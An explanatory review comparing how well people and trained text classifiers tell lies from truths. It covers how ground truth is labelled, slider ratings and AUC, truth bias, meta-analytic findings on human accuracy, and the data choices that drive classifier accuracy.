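# Human and machine judgement of whether a statement is true: slider ratings compared with automated classifiers

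## How a judgement of truth is collected and scored

Deception detection is the task of telling honest statements from lies. Psychologists have studied how well people do it for over a century, mostly by showing them statements whose honesty the researchers already know and asking them to judge whether each one is honest. More recently, computer scientists have built classifiers for the same task, which are programs that learn from statements already marked truthful or deceptive and then predict the mark for a new one. Both groups do this work with courts, police interviews and border control in mind.

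If a person and a program judge the same statements, which of them separates the lies from the truths better, and do they do better together than either does alone? *A Tutorial for Deception Detection Analysis* (Zloteanu and Vuorre, 2024) reports that people average about 54% correct, where guessing would give 50%. *How human judgment impairs automated deception detection performance* (Kleinberg and Verschuere, 2020) surveys text classifiers that score between 64% and 80%. These percentages are only a rough guide, because they depend on how the researchers gathered the lies and where they set the cutoff between "truth" and "lie".

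### Where the labels come from

Ground truth is what the researchers know or assume about whether each statement was a lie. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (2026), a pooled review of classifier studies, uses a stricter definition that accepts only empirical evidence, not inference.

The label concerns the writer's honesty, not whether the statement is correct. Somebody who sincerely believes that the Earth is flat, and argues for it, is mistaken but isn't lying (Velutharambath, Wührl and Klinger, 2024, *Can Factual Statements be Deceptive?*). Somebody who writes the same argument but thinks the Earth is round is lying. A true statement can also be deceptive. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger, 2025) gives the example of "The Earth revolves around the Sun", written by somebody who believes otherwise and only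 wants to seem well informed. In this literature, veracity therefore depends on what the author believed and intended. A fact-checker, by contrast, compares a claim with evidence about the world and doesn't need to know anything about the author.

This means nobody can label statements afterwards by reading them closely, so the labels have to come from how the researchers collected the statements.

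The most direct way to collect true and false statements is to tell people whether to lie or tell the truth. Kleinberg and Verschuere asked participants online about their most significant non-work activity of the coming week. Truth-tellers described their own plan. Each liar saw three plans that truth-tellers had submitted, said which ones did not apply to them, and then had to pretend that one of those was theirs. Lies and truths covered the same sorts of plan, so a judge could not do well just by noticing the topic. Some of the statements in *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection* (Verschuere, Lin and colleagues, 2023) came from a mock crime, in which liars had just staged the theft of an exam and then claimed to have been on campus as ordinary students.

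Telling participants when to lie makes the labels reliable but the lies somewhat artificial. Velutharambath, Wührl and Klinger argue that a person told to write something false may be concentrating on producing a deceptive text without really trying to deceive anyone. Verschuere and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their own experiments and call for studies of lies that people choose to tell.

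Researchers can instead use statements from real life, where the motive is genuine but the label is often a guess. In one set of courtroom clips, the labels are based on the evidence and the verdict, so a jury's mistake would make them wrong. Games such as Diplomacy are a partial exception, because the rules help establish who was deceiving whom. Researchers can also ask writers whether they believe what they wrote. Velutharambath, Wührl and Klinger gave people prompts such as "convince me that eating watermelon seeds will cause indigestion", asked afterwards whether they believed the claim, and marked the text deceptive if they did not. In the 2025 follow-up, researchers asked about belief both before and after the writing, because arguing for a claim can change the writer's opinion.

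*The Deception Archive as a repository of standardized datasets* (2026) sorts collections of statements into five categories by how trustworthy their labels are. In the first and most trustworthy, anyone can check each statement independently. In the second, the experimenters assigned the lies, but outsiders can't verify a given statement. The third contains labels inferred from strong external indicators, the fourth contains labels inferred from weak indicators or someone's opinion, and the fifth is for collections that mix these types. Of the archive's 41 datasets, 22 are in the second category. Kleinberg and Verschuere's plans seem to fit there too, because the researchers knew who had instructions to lie, but nobody checked whether the truth-tellers did what they said they would.

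### The slider

Whatever its origin, the label usually has two values. *UNIDECOR* (2023), which merges earlier collections into one format, labels each statement as either truthful or deceptive. In most experiments, judges choose between the same two labels, though Zloteanu and Vuorre note that some researchers add an "unsure" option or use a graded scale of honesty.

A slider is a graded scale with many positions. In Kleinberg and Verschuere's version, it runs from 0 (certainly truthful) to 100 (certainly deceptive). It starts at 50, which the instructions describe as undecided, and moving it further from 50 expresses more certainty. The judge therefore gives both a verdict and a degree of confidence in one movement. A forced answer records only the verdict, so a judge who is nearly sure and one who is more or less guessing can both be recorded as answering "lie".

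The choice of range was deliberate. Before a classifier gives its verdict it computes a class probability, a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the statement is to be deceptive, and a score of 0.99 is a more confident prediction of a lie than 0.60. Kleinberg and Verschuere wanted human answers in the same form, so that a slider at 70 could sit next to a score of 0.70. (The likeness is one of form. Nothing guarantees that 70% of the statements a person puts at 70 are lies, and for that matter nothing guarantees it for the program.)

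Other teams used different scales, so their raw ratings are not directly comparable. The slider in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) ran from −50 (deceptive) to +50 (truthful) and started at 0. Verschuere and colleagues used a scale from −100 (totally deceitful) to +100 (totally truthful). A rating of 70 on Kleinberg and Verschuere's slider corresponds to −20 on the first scale and −40 on the second.

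The midpoint is the least informative position on any of these scales. A judge may leave the slider there because they are unsure or because they don't want to bother moving it. Kleinberg and Verschuere collected about three ratings per statement and took the mean, which reduces the influence of individual judges' quirks. But a mean near the midpoint can also hide sharp disagreement, since ratings of 10, 50 and 90 have the same mean as three ratings of 50.

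Rating statements on a scale doesn't seem to make people better judges of truth than giving a forced answer. Some communication researchers had claimed that it did, but Levine, Shaw and Shulman (2010), in *Assessing Deception Detection Accuracy with Dichotomous Truth-Lie Judgments and Continuous Scaling*, compared the two methods with 140 participants and concluded that the apparent advantage was largely an artefact of the different spread of the two kinds of measurement. The slider is still useful because it permits a finer analysis and a comparison with a machine's score.

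### Six invented statements

Scoring slider ratings against a two-valued label requires choosing a threshold, the point on the scale at which a rating counts as a verdict of "lie". Here are six made-up statements, three of them lies, with one judge's ratings on the 0-to-100 scale and the resulting verdicts at thresholds of 50 and 35.

| Statement | Ground truth | Rating | Verdict at 50 | Verdict at 35 |
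| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | lie | 62 | lie | lie |
| B | lie | 46 | truth | lie |
| C | lie | 38 | truth | lie |
| D | truth | 44 | truth | lie |
| E | truth | 30 | truth | truth |
| F | truth | 18 | truth | truth |

The lie detection rate, or true positive rate, is the share of lies that the judge calls lies. The truth detection rate, or true negative rate, is the share of truths that the judge calls truths. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct.

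The same ratings give different accuracy at different thresholds. With the threshold at 50, the judge catches one of the three lies and clears all three truths, so accuracy is four out of six, or 67%. With the threshold at 35, the judge catches all three lies but wrongly accuses D, so the lie detection rate is 100%, the truth detection rate is 67% and accuracy is five out of six, or 83%.

Accuracy therefore depends partly on a choice unrelated to what the judge noticed in the statements. Zloteanu and Vuorre criticise decades of research for reporting percent correct, because that figure combines how well people can tell lies from truths with how readily they say "lie".

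The AUC avoids the problem because it doesn't use a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen lie has a higher deception rating than a randomly chosen truth, with a tie counting as half. Three lies and three truths make nine pairs. A (62) and B (46) are rated above all three truths, while C (38) is rated above E and F but below D. Eight of the nine pairs are therefore in the right order, which gives an AUC of 0.89. Guessing produces a score of 0.5, and a score of 1 means that every lie is rated above every truth.

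AUC stands for "area under the curve". The curve is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC), which plots the lie detection rate against the share of truths wrongly called lies as the threshold moves from one end of the scale to the other. The area under it equals the result of the pair count.

Now add 15 to every rating. The lies move to 77, 61 and 53, and the truths to 59, 45 and 33. At the old threshold of 50 the verdicts change: B, C and D, which all passed as truthful before, now come out as lies. Accuracy rises from 67% to 83%, just as it did when the threshold dropped by 15, and for the same reason. But each lie is above exactly the truths it was above before, so the AUC is still 0.89. The same holds for any change that keeps the ratings in order, such as halving them all. (On a real slider, a large enough shift would jam several ratings against the end at 100 and create ties, and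 then the AUC could move.)

At a threshold of 50, this judge judges five of the six statements truthful, although only three are. This is an example of truth bias, the tendency to judge statements truthful more often than the share of truths warrants. Lowering the threshold corrects most of this bias.

A second judge rates the three lies 70, 50 and 30, and gives the three truths the same ratings. The average is 50, so this judge isn't biased in either direction. Of the nine pairs, three are in the right order, three are in the wrong order and three are ties, for an AUC of 0.5. At any threshold, this judge accuses as many truth-tellers as liars and gets half the verdicts right. Bias and inability to discriminate are separate faults, and changing the threshold can't fix an inability to discriminate.

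A lean does lower the AUC if it affects some statements more than others. If the first judge's ratings for the three lies each drop by 10 points and the ratings for the truths stay the same, the lies are rated 52, 36 and 28. Only six of the nine pairs are then in the right order, and the AUC falls to 0.67.

Researchers can also cheat, usually by accident, by choosing a threshold after seeing the labels. A threshold of 35 works very well for these six statements, but only someone who had seen the labels would have picked it. Verschuere and colleagues avoided this by finding the best cut-off in one study and applying it to the data of another. Kleinberg and Verschuere set their human threshold at 52, which they call the chance level, and dropped three averaged ratings that fell exactly on it. That number matches the accuracy of random guessing on their test set, but it isn't obvious why that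 should determine the threshold on a slider. Using 52 instead of 50 doesn't change the AUC.

### Cohen's d and the base rate

Some studies report the gap between lies and truths as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread within each group (the pooled standard deviation). The first judge's ratings average 48.7 for lies and 30.7 for truths, a gap of 18 points. The pooled standard deviation is about 12.6 points, so d is about 1.4. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. If ratings of lies and of truths both follow bell curves of equal width, these correspond to AUCs of about 0.56 and 0.71, so even a "large" effect leaves a lot of overlap. Adding 15 to every rating changes neither d nor the AUC.

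The size of a standardised difference depends on which spread it is divided by. Verschuere and colleagues take the difference between each judge's ratings of lies and truths, then divide the average of these differences by their spread across judges. The result measures how consistently judges tell lies from truths, and it can be large even when the ratings of individual statements overlap a good deal.

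The base rate is the share of statements in a set that are lies. Experimenters typically use one lie for every truth, as in the example. Liars would be far rarer at an airport, where Kleinberg and Verschuere imagine such methods being used. When lies are rare, accuracy can be high even if the judge misses most of them. Suppose that 50 travellers in 1,000 are lying and that the first judge's detection rates stay the same. With the threshold at 50, the judge catches about 17 liars, accuses no honest traveller and is right 97% of the time. Calling everybody truthful would be right 95% of the time. With the threshold at 35, the judge catches all 50 liars but also accuses about 317 honest travellers, so accuracy falls to 68%. The AUC is 0.89 in both cases, and would be at any base rate, because it is calculated from pairs of one lie and one truth.

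## How well people tell lies from truths unaided

The figure of 54% correct comes from *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006), a meta-analysis that pools the results of 206 published and unpublished reports, the earliest from 1941. In these, 24,483 people judged 6,651 statements. Bond and DePaulo left out experiments in which the judges had training, physiological equipment or any acquaintance with the speaker, so the pooled figures describe immediate, unaided judgements of strangers. In a typical experiment, about 40 judges each saw or heard 16 people make one statement apiece, and each statement lasted a little under a minute. In nearly every experiment, half of the statements were lies.

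In 292 groups, judges labelled statements as lies or truths, and the average group was right 53.98% of the time (53.46% when more precise results are given more weight). Group averages ranged from 31% to 73%, but fewer than one in seven exceeded 60%. Much of this spread is noise from small experiments. Bond and DePaulo estimate that real differences between experiments have a standard deviation of only about 4.5 percentage points, and they think the occasional report of 70% accuracy is most likely due to chance.

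Bond and DePaulo could separate the results for truths and lies in 207 groups of judges, who recognised 61.34% of truths and 47.55% of lies. (The paper's abstract gives the second figure as 47%, and other authors often quote that.) A coin flip would have caught slightly more lies, but it would also have accused more honest people, because the judges called about 57% of all statements truthful. Groups that caught more lies tended to recognise fewer truths, with a correlation of −0.53, where 0 means no relation and −1 a perfect inverse one. Bond and DePaulo attribute this to some groups being more suspicious than others, not more skilled.

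They also calculated d′ ("d-prime"), which measures how far apart lies and truths are in apparent honesty after removing judges' bias towards one answer. It averages 0.24, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.57 if apparent honesty follows bell curves of equal width. The same paper gives a Cohen's d of roughly 0.40, larger than most effects that social psychologists study, but this measures the gap between lies and truths relative to how much judges differ from one another, which is very little. People can tell lies from truths slightly better than chance, but not well enough to be much help in judging a single statement.

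### Medium and profession

These are Bond and DePaulo's weighted averages for different kinds of experiment.

| Judges or medium | Statements judged truthful | Correct verdicts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Silent video | 52.2% | 50.5% |
| Sound only | 58.8% | 53.0% |
| Video with sound | 56.3% | 54.0% |
| Lay judges | 55.7% | 53.3% |
| Professionals | 52.3% | 54.5% |

Judges who could see but not hear the speaker performed at about chance. For written transcripts, Bond and DePaulo report only comparisons within the same experiment. In ten of these, judges did better with a transcript than with silent video (d = 0.28). Transcripts did not differ significantly from sound alone or from video with sound. Most of what people use to detect lies therefore seems to be in the words.

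The professionals included police officers, judges, psychiatrists, job interviewers and auditors. Their lead of about one point disappears once Bond and DePaulo adjust for differences between the experiments. In 20 comparisons where professionals and lay people judged the same statements, the lay people did very slightly better, but the difference was well within chance (d = 0.025). Professionals were more likely to judge a statement a lie. This may come from experience of being lied to, but Bond and DePaulo point out that student judges, unlike professionals, were often assessing their peers.

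### Truth bias and the share of lies

Truth bias might start before the judge has considered the statement. In *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, the communication researcher Timothy Levine proposes that people presume honesty when they communicate, and don't normally think of the possibility of a lie until something triggers suspicion. He regards this presumption as sensible, because conversation would hardly work without it and most people are honest most of the time, with a few prolific liars telling a large share of the lies. But it also makes people easy to fool now and then.

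An experimenter who asks "is this person lying?" gives people a reason to suspect a lie. Levine (2021) argues in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* that without such a prompt, people catch almost no lies as they hear them. If so, the 47.55% figure overstates how many lies people notice in ordinary conversation.

Truth bias alone would leave accuracy at 50% on an even mix of lies and truths. Levine's *Deception and Deception Detection* suggests that the extra four points arise because a small proportion of people are very bad liars who usually give themselves away, while for everyone else an honest manner has little to do with honesty. In the meta-analysis, judges wrongly accuse 38.66% of truth-tellers and correctly identify 47.55% of lies. If they accuse competent liars at the same rate as truth-tellers and catch every incompetent liar, about one liar in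 seven would have to be incompetent to produce these figures. This doesn't prove that such liars exist, since many liars who were each slightly detectable would produce the same average.

Truth bias can also be explained without assuming that people believe statements by default. On one account, when a statement gives judges little evidence, they rely on what they know about people in general, which is that most tell the truth. That would also explain why judges who expect deception can be biased towards calling statements lies. Bond and DePaulo emphasise the social pressure not to call a statement a lie, because doing so implies that the speaker is a liar. In their data, judges who were talking to the speaker called 65% of statements truthful, compared with 56% for judges watching somebody else's conversation.

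Truth bias still appears in recent research. *Autism and detecting verbal truth and lies*, published in 2026, reports one verdict from each of 394 judges, about half of them autistic. The non-autistic judges recognised 70% of truths and 45% of lies, close to the rates found twenty years earlier. The autistic judges recognised 68% of truths but only 26% of lies.

When judges do better on truths than on lies, their overall score depends on how many of each they see. Levine and his colleague Hee Sun Park put this into a formula:

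accuracy = (share of truths × truth detection rate) + (share of lies × lie detection rate)

If half the statements are true and half are lies, Bond and DePaulo's rates give an overall accuracy of 0.5 × 61.34% + 0.5 × 47.55%, or 54.4%. If 90% are true, they give 0.9 × 61.34% + 0.1 × 47.55%, or 60.0%. Accuracy rises because the judges see more truths, which they tend to get right, and not because they have become better at telling truths from lies.

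Their accusations are also much less reliable when lies are rare. If 100 of 1,000 statements were lies, these judges would correctly identify about 48 of them but mistake about 348 truthful statements for lies, so only 12% of their accusations would be right. If half the statements were lies, 55% of their accusations would be right.

The formula assumes that both detection rates stay the same when the proportion of lies changes. Levine reports that the straight-line relationship holds in experiments that vary this proportion. Outside the laboratory, however, people may become more suspicious where they expect lies, and Bond and DePaulo add that liars can choose trusting targets. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (Levine and Serota, 2025) reanalyses Bond and DePaulo's data in light of truth-default theory, focusing on truth bias and the consequences of the field's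 usual practice of using equal numbers of lies and truths.

### Wrong cues or weak cues

Perhaps people do badly because they look for the wrong signs. In a survey of 58 countries, people in 51 of them named a liar's gaze more often than any other sign, although looking away has almost no connection with lying. Or people may look for roughly the right signs, but liars hardly show them. Teaching people better cues would help if they are looking for the wrong signs, but would do little if liars hardly show the right ones.

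In *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, Hartwig and Bond (2011) tested the two explanations using the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed to study judgements from uncertain evidence. The model treats everything a judge might notice about a speaker as a cue. Each cue has one correlation with whether the speaker is lying and another with whether judges think so. For example, judges tend to believe detailed statements (detail has a correlation of −0.37 with being judged deceptive), and detailed statements do tend to be honest (−0.20 with being deceptive).

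Their first meta-analysis covered 66 cues and found that people don't judge deception the way they say they do. Eye contact correlated only −0.15 with being judged deceptive. Seeming incompetent (0.59) and sounding ambivalent (0.49) had much stronger correlations, though people rarely mention either when asked how they spot lies.

Hartwig and Bond then compared how 57 cues correlated with judges' verdicts and with actual lying. Cues that made speakers more likely to be judged liars also tended to be more common when they were lying, and the correlation between the two sets of results was 0.59. It rose to 0.72 in a third analysis, limited to studies that measured both on the same speakers. But the cues were related much more strongly to judges' verdicts, with an average correlation of about 0.25, than to actual lying, where the average was only 0.09.

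Judges presumably use several cues at once, so the fourth analysis combined them. In the lens model, if the errors in its two sets of predictions are unrelated, a judge's accuracy is the product of three quantities:

accuracy = predictability of lying × predictability of verdicts × match

0.21 = 0.36 × 0.63 × 0.93

The average accuracy Bond and DePaulo found equals a correlation of 0.21 between verdicts and truth. A statistical combination of cues predicts who is lying with a correlation of 0.36, and a combination of the same cues predicts what judges will decide with a correlation of 0.63. The two sets of predictions correlate at 0.93, a figure that would be low if judges relied on the wrong cues.

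A perfect match would raise accuracy only from 0.21 to 0.23. Stronger cues would help far more. In lens-model studies of other kinds of judgement, cues predict the right answer with an average correlation of 0.80, compared with 0.36 for lie detection. If cues to lying were that strong, the same judges would reach an accuracy of 0.47.

Hartwig and Bond acknowledge a weak point in this argument in a footnote. They calculated the 0.93 from the other three numbers, which come from different sets of studies, and had to assume that the two sets of errors are unrelated. If the errors are as closely related as is typical in other fields, the match falls to between 0.73 and 0.86. Even if the match is only 0.73, making it perfect would raise judges' accuracy only to about 0.27, so weak cues are still the bigger problem.

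Participants in *I Told You So! Verbal cue beliefs are associated with truth detection* (2026) correctly identified only two of ten verbal cues that distinguish lies from truths. Those with more accurate beliefs about these cues were better at recognising truths but no better at recognising lies.

How much could somebody achieve by using the available cues as well as possible? Hartwig and Bond (2014), in *Lie Detection from Multiple Cues*, pooled 144 samples of speakers, with 26,866 statements, in which researchers had scored at least two cues and fitted a formula to predict lying. The formulas' predictions had a correlation of 0.52 with the truth. This is too flattering, because each formula was fitted to statements whose labels the researchers already knew. For new statements Hartwig and Bond estimate 0.42, equivalent to 67.9% correct. The best single cue in a study had an average correlation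 of 0.43 before any such correction, so adding further cues brought only a modest gain. (That is one reason to expect some benefit from asking judges to rate a single good cue, such as detail.)

People therefore score about 14 points lower than a formula could using behaviour that people can observe. Weak cues explain why both fall well short of 100%, but not why people do worse than the formula. Hartwig and Bond point out that the formula has an easier task, since it starts from many statements made in similar circumstances and already labelled as lies or truths. A judge in an ordinary experiment has no such examples. Judges may also do worse because they apply the cues inconsistently or respond to things that researchers did not measure, as the 0.63 in the lens equation suggests.

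Even 68% may be too high. *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues* (Brennen and Magnussen, 2022) describes simulations in which a slight preference among journals for positive results would produce much the same published research on cues, even if people could not use any cue to spot a lie.

### Confidence, experience and training

Levine (2022) notes in *Content, context, cues, and demeanor in deception detection* that people tend to overestimate their ability to detect lies. Across 108 studies with 16,537 participants, accuracy had no significant relation to a judge's confidence, age, experience, education or gender. A trusting disposition seems to affect the kind of mistake people make, but not their overall accuracy. According to the research that *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?* (2025) reviews, trusting people believe more statements, including lies.

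The result on confidence gives reason to doubt that how far a judge moves a slider is informative, but it doesn't settle the question because it compares one judge with another. A judge who is no better than average could still be right more often about the statements they feel sure of.

Training appears to help more than experience. One widely used technique, Criteria-Based Content Analysis, has people score a statement for features that are supposed to come from real memories, such as unexpected complications or admitting to having forgotten something. In many studies, trained judges are right around 70% of the time. Brennen and Magnussen cite an analysis suggesting that this figure is about 12 points too high, and should be about 58%, because researchers had confused the judges' own accuracy with the accuracy of the best statistical use of their scores.

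Other methods change the interview to make lying harder, for instance by asking for events in a different order or encouraging the speaker to say more. Pooled estimates of accuracy for judges trained in this approach are 70% to 75%. Critics who reanalysed the data behind one of those estimates found a much smaller benefit, and the most favourable results came from the least reliable data. In one study, experienced US police officers improved from barely above chance to about 90% accuracy after eight hours of training, but one laboratory has produced much of the evidence for that method.

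Brennen and Magnussen also worry that somebody who judges twenty statements in a row learns what counts as long or detailed in that particular set. A police officer with one statement from one suspect can't do this. They suggest testing each trained judge on a single statement, or going back to existing studies and counting only each judge's first verdict.

### Low stakes and missing context

Critics of laboratory research have long objected that the people who lie in it have nothing to lose. A student who lies because an experimenter told them to has little reason to feel the fear and guilt that, according to these critics, give real liars away.

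In 42 comparisons within experiments, Bond and DePaulo found that judges were slightly better at telling lies from truths when the speakers had an incentive to be believed (d = 0.17). But across the literature as a whole, accuracy was nearly the same with motivated speakers (53.9%) as with unmotivated ones (53.4%). In Hartwig and Bond's 2014 review, multiple cues predicted highly motivated lies about as well as lies told with no special motivation (0.55 and 0.54). Most of the highly motivated liars were covering up a crime, typically in a real investigation.

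A likely reason is that an innocent suspect is frightened too. Bond and DePaulo found that speakers with an incentive to be believed looked less honest whether or not they were lying. Still, only 16 of the 144 samples in the 2014 review involved highly motivated lies, and such lies might show different cues even if they are no easier to detect overall. The objection could be partly right, but nothing so far suggests that higher stakes would raise accuracy from 54% to a useful level.

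The other common objection is that judges in these experiments can only watch or listen. They can't ask questions, check a claim or find out what the speaker stands to gain. Bond and DePaulo accept this. When people describe how they discovered a real lie, they usually mention physical evidence, information from another person or a confession, and hardly ever the speaker's behaviour at the time. They often discovered the lie days or weeks after it was told.

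Experiments have found no significant difference in accuracy between a speaker's conversation partner and an outside observer. Levine reports that observers are more likely to believe an answer if they have heard somebody question the speaker, but they don't become more accurate. Information that bears on the content of the statement does seem to help. Levine found higher accuracy when judges knew the context or when interviewers asked well-chosen questions, and Brennen and Magnussen recommend letting a suspect give a free account before gradually introducing evidence that might contradict it.

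The objection is therefore valid against using 54% as a measure of how well people uncover lies in general. It is weaker when people are compared with text classifiers, which usually also have only the statement to work from.

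## How well trained text classifiers do

A text classifier learns whatever patterns separate the lies from the truths in its training statements. Those patterns may come from lying or from the way the researchers collected the statements, and a high accuracy figure alone can't distinguish between the two.

### From labelled statements to a verdict

Kleinberg, van der Toolen and colleagues (2018), in *Automated verbal credibility assessment of intentions*, built a classifier with airport screening in mind. To collect labelled statements, they asked people online, just before a weekend, to write at least 80 words about something they would be doing. Truth-tellers described a real plan, while liars had to claim an activity they had just said they were not planning. This produced 80 truthful and 79 deceptive statements.

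Kleinberg and colleagues next converted each statement into 92 numbers using Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program with a dictionary of words for each of its categories. Each number is the percentage of the statement's words that fall into one of the 92 categories in their version of LIWC. For example, "saw" and "heard" count as perceptual words, "until" as a time word, and "know" as a word about thinking.

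Loconte, Russo and colleagues (2023), in *Verbal lie detection using Large Language Models*, summarise why psychologists expect some of these numbers to differ between lies and truths. Memories of real events should contain more sights, sounds, places and times than invented accounts. Liars may distance themselves from a story by saying "I" less often. Inventing a story also takes mental effort, so lies may be shorter and simpler.

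Then comes training. Kleinberg and colleagues used a support vector machine, which treats the 92 numbers as coordinates, so that each statement is a point in a 92-dimensional space. It looks for a flat boundary with the truths on one side, the lies on the other and as wide a gap as possible between them. (Real lies and truths overlap, so some points end up on the wrong side.) A simpler method, logistic regression, multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a class probability:

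class probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−sum))

A sum of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a sum of 1 gives 0.73 and a sum of 3 gives 0.95. Training finds the weights that best reproduce the labels.

With 92 numbers per statement and fewer than 160 statements, some combination of weights will fit the labels by chance. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore held out a fifth of the statements for testing. The classifier got 25 of these 31 right (80.65%), but with so few statements the 95% confidence interval runs from 63% to 93%.

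Cross-validation makes better use of a small dataset. Researchers divide the statements into, say, ten parts, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until they have tested on every part. The way they divide the statements can greatly affect the measured accuracy. Loconte and colleagues kept each writer's statements on the same side of the split, because a model already trained on a writer's style may have an unfair advantage. They also cite an earlier project on a collection of opinions in which accuracy ranged from 63% to 90%, depending on how the researchers split the data.

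In a harder test, Kleinberg and colleagues repeated their study with 385 new participants and ran the old classifier on the new statements without retraining it. Accuracy fell to 61.3%. It was 63.1% for the new participants who had read a detailed example statement before writing, as everyone in the first experiment had.

The small test set could explain part of the drop, but the first experiment also had a flaw. It gave liars slightly more specific instructions than truth-tellers, such as "Going on a holiday to Spain with a friend" instead of "Going on a holiday". Liars mentioned more people and places than truth-tellers did. When both groups received the same instructions in the second experiment, those differences were roughly half as large. The original classifier may therefore have been detecting the effects of the instructions as well as the lies. Its held-out test could not have revealed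 this, because the same instructions had shaped the test statements.

### What the numbers keep and lose

LIWC is one of several ways to represent text, and each discards different information from a sentence such as "On Friday I drove Anna to the bank, and Tom waited outside."

Word categories turn the sentence into a set of percentages. One of its twelve words is a first-person pronoun, so that category gets 8.3%, and words for movement, place and time count towards their own categories. Replacing Anna with Maria and Friday with Sunday doesn't change the numbers. The percentages show what kinds of words a person uses, but not what the sentence is about. Their advantage is that people can interpret them. For example, a psychologist can check whether the weight on "I" agrees with the theory.

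Word counts give the classifier one number for each word, such as "Anna" or "bank", often with more weight on words that appear in few statements. They lose word order, so "On Friday I drove Anna to the bank, and Tom waited outside" has the same counts as "On Friday I drove Tom to the bank, and Anna waited outside". Counting pairs of neighbouring words, such as "drove Anna", recovers some of the order. Word counts also treat "bank" and "building society" as unrelated, and they don't distinguish a bank that lends money from the bank of a river.

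An embedding is a list of perhaps several hundred numbers that places a piece of text near others with similar meanings. "I gave Anna a lift" ends up close to "I drove Anna". Newer embeddings depend on the surrounding words, so "bank" gets different numbers next to "river" than next to "loan". They keep far more of the text's meaning and word order, but no single number stands for pronouns or places, which makes it hard to explain to a court why the classifier labelled a statement true or false.

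Such embeddings usually come from a language model already trained on a huge amount of ordinary text. Researchers can fine-tune the model, or continue training it on labelled truths and lies, so that its internal numbers adapt to the task. They then don't have to decide in advance which features of a statement matter.

### The pooled result

*Deception detection with machine learning* (Constâncio, Tsunoda and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 81 papers from 2011 to 2021, including some that used video or voice. Reported performance ranged from 51% to 100%, and nineteen papers reported accuracy above 90%. The review did not pool the results because the studies were too different.

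In October 2026, Riccardo Loconte and four co-authors pooled accuracy results for classifiers that use only text. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* covers 289 reports and 6,136 classifiers. The pooled estimate uses the 3,653 classifiers with enough information, which come from 161 reports and 97 datasets. Their average accuracy is 74.4% (95% confidence interval 71.2% to 77.4%) on a test with equal numbers of lies and truths.

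The classifiers' average accuracy of 74.4% is about 20 points above the average for people. If a classifier's scores for lies and truths follow bell curves of equal width, and the threshold is midway between them, 74.4% corresponds to an AUC of about 0.82, compared with 0.57 for people in Bond and DePaulo's data. But the two averages come from different kinds of statements. About 42% of the reports in the 2026 meta-analysis concern fake reviews, and another 8% concern spam emails or text messages, which a typical lie-detection experiment with human judges doesn't include. Only 16% deal with accounts of past events.

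The confidence interval also doesn't measure how much classifiers differ. The meta-analysis separately estimates how much accuracy varies between datasets and between reports. Together, these estimates imply that a new report on a new dataset would have roughly a two-in-three chance of an accuracy between 54% and 88%. So 74.4% is a poor prediction of any particular classifier's accuracy.

These classifiers also don't make good use of an uneven mix of lies and truths. If 60% of the statements belong to one class, average accuracy rises to 77.0%, and if 90% do, it rises to 83.6%. In the second case, a program that always gave the more common answer would be right 90% of the time.

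### Which choices matter

The reviewers then estimated how accuracy changes with the way researchers collect the data, build the classifier and test it. The table gives the main predicted values from the 2026 meta-analysis.

| Choice | Predicted accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Ground truth | verifiable for each statement 82.2%; assigned by experimenters but not verifiable 87.9%; inferred from plausible evidence 77.0% |
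| Source of statements | offline experiment 62.0%; online experiment 80.5%; found online 83.1% |
| Representation | word categories and similar features 78.0%; word counts 81.1%; embeddings 79.5%; a combination 81.9% |
| Type of model | traditional statistical model 79.9%; fine-tuned and similar language models 83.4%; large language models 78.7% |
| Test | cross-validation 81.1%; held-out part of the same dataset 81.7%; different dataset 76.4% |

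Most of these values are close to 80% or higher, although the pooled figure is 74.4%. The main reason is that the pooled figure assumes equal numbers of lies and truths, while the values in the table are averages over the actual datasets. Many datasets have more of one class than the other, which raises accuracy. The averages also reflect the mix of studies in the literature, and nearly three quarters of the classifiers used assigned but unverifiable labels, the type with the highest predicted accuracy. The values are therefore useful for comparing rows or categories, but they don't show that classifiers are 80% accurate.

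The table omits the predicted accuracy for labels inferred from weak evidence, such as other people's impressions of who was lying. I left this value, 12.8%, out because it shouldn't count as evidence about classifiers. On an even mix of lies and truths, reversing the answers of a classifier that bad would make them right 87% of the time. The main text of the meta-analysis attributes low accuracy with inferred labels to noise, but random mistakes in the labels only pull accuracy towards 50%, not far below it. A better explanation, given in a note to the estimate, is that nearly all datasets with such labels consist of material found online, so the statistical model can't separate the effect of the labels from the effect of the source. The 12.8% is a by-product of that problem.

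Even without it, the choice of data matters more than the choice of model. Moving from an offline to an online experiment raises predicted accuracy by 18.5 points. The reviewers suggest this is because online datasets are larger, with a median of 1,031 statements per report against 277 offline. The difference may also reflect the contrast between psychologists, who tend to run small controlled studies, and computer scientists, who tend to use whatever large datasets are available.

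High accuracy may also come from a shortcut in some datasets. The highest predicted accuracy for any source is 96.5%, for datasets that mix several sources, though this is based on only 31 classifiers from six reports. If the truths come from one place and the lies from another, a classifier can do well by telling the places apart. The reviewers raise this concern about the most frequently reused datasets, in which the genuine hotel reviews come from a travel website and the fake ones from paid writers. A quarter of all the reports used these datasets.

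Accuracy is 5.7 points higher when nobody can verify the ground truth labels than when they are verifiable. This is also odd, because one would expect unverifiable labels to contain more mistakes and therefore to lower accuracy. The reviewers think that assigning people to lie or tell the truth may separate the two groups more cleanly. As the weekend plans show, such assignment can also leave traces of the instructions in the text.

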